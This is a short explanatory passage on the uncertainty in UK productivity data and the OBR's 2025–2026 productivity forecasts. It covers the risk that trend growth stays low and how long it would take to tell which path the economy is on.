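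Poor data have made the latest figures harder to interpret. IPPR's *Navigating in the fog* reports that before the pandemic, estimates of annual productivity growth typically changed by about 0.6 points, up or down, within three years. The Resolution Foundation puts official productivity growth at −0.5 per cent for the year to the second quarter of 2025, slightly better than the −0.7 per cent the OBR had expected. Analysts at Pantheon Macroeconomics, quoted in City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*, obtained growth of 2.1 per cent by using tax records instead of the labour force survey. They thought it too pessimistic to assume that the stagnation of the past 15 years would last forever.

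In November 2025, the OBR lowered its forecast for trend productivity growth but still projected some recovery, from 0.7 per cent in 2026 to 1.0 per cent in 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) accompanied the cut and set out alternative scenarios. In March 2026, the OBR described its updated economic forecast as little changed.

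The remaining risk is large. City AM's *Productivity growth twitchy in wake-up call for OBR and Reeves* mentions that the OBR had earlier considered trend growth staying at 0.3 per cent. If that happened from 2026 to 2030, productivity would end the period 2.7 per cent below the new central path. If annual growth varies as much as in the calculation above, the average shortfall in annual growth would take about 13 years to become statistically significant, so the government will have to set several budgets without knowing which path the economy is on.
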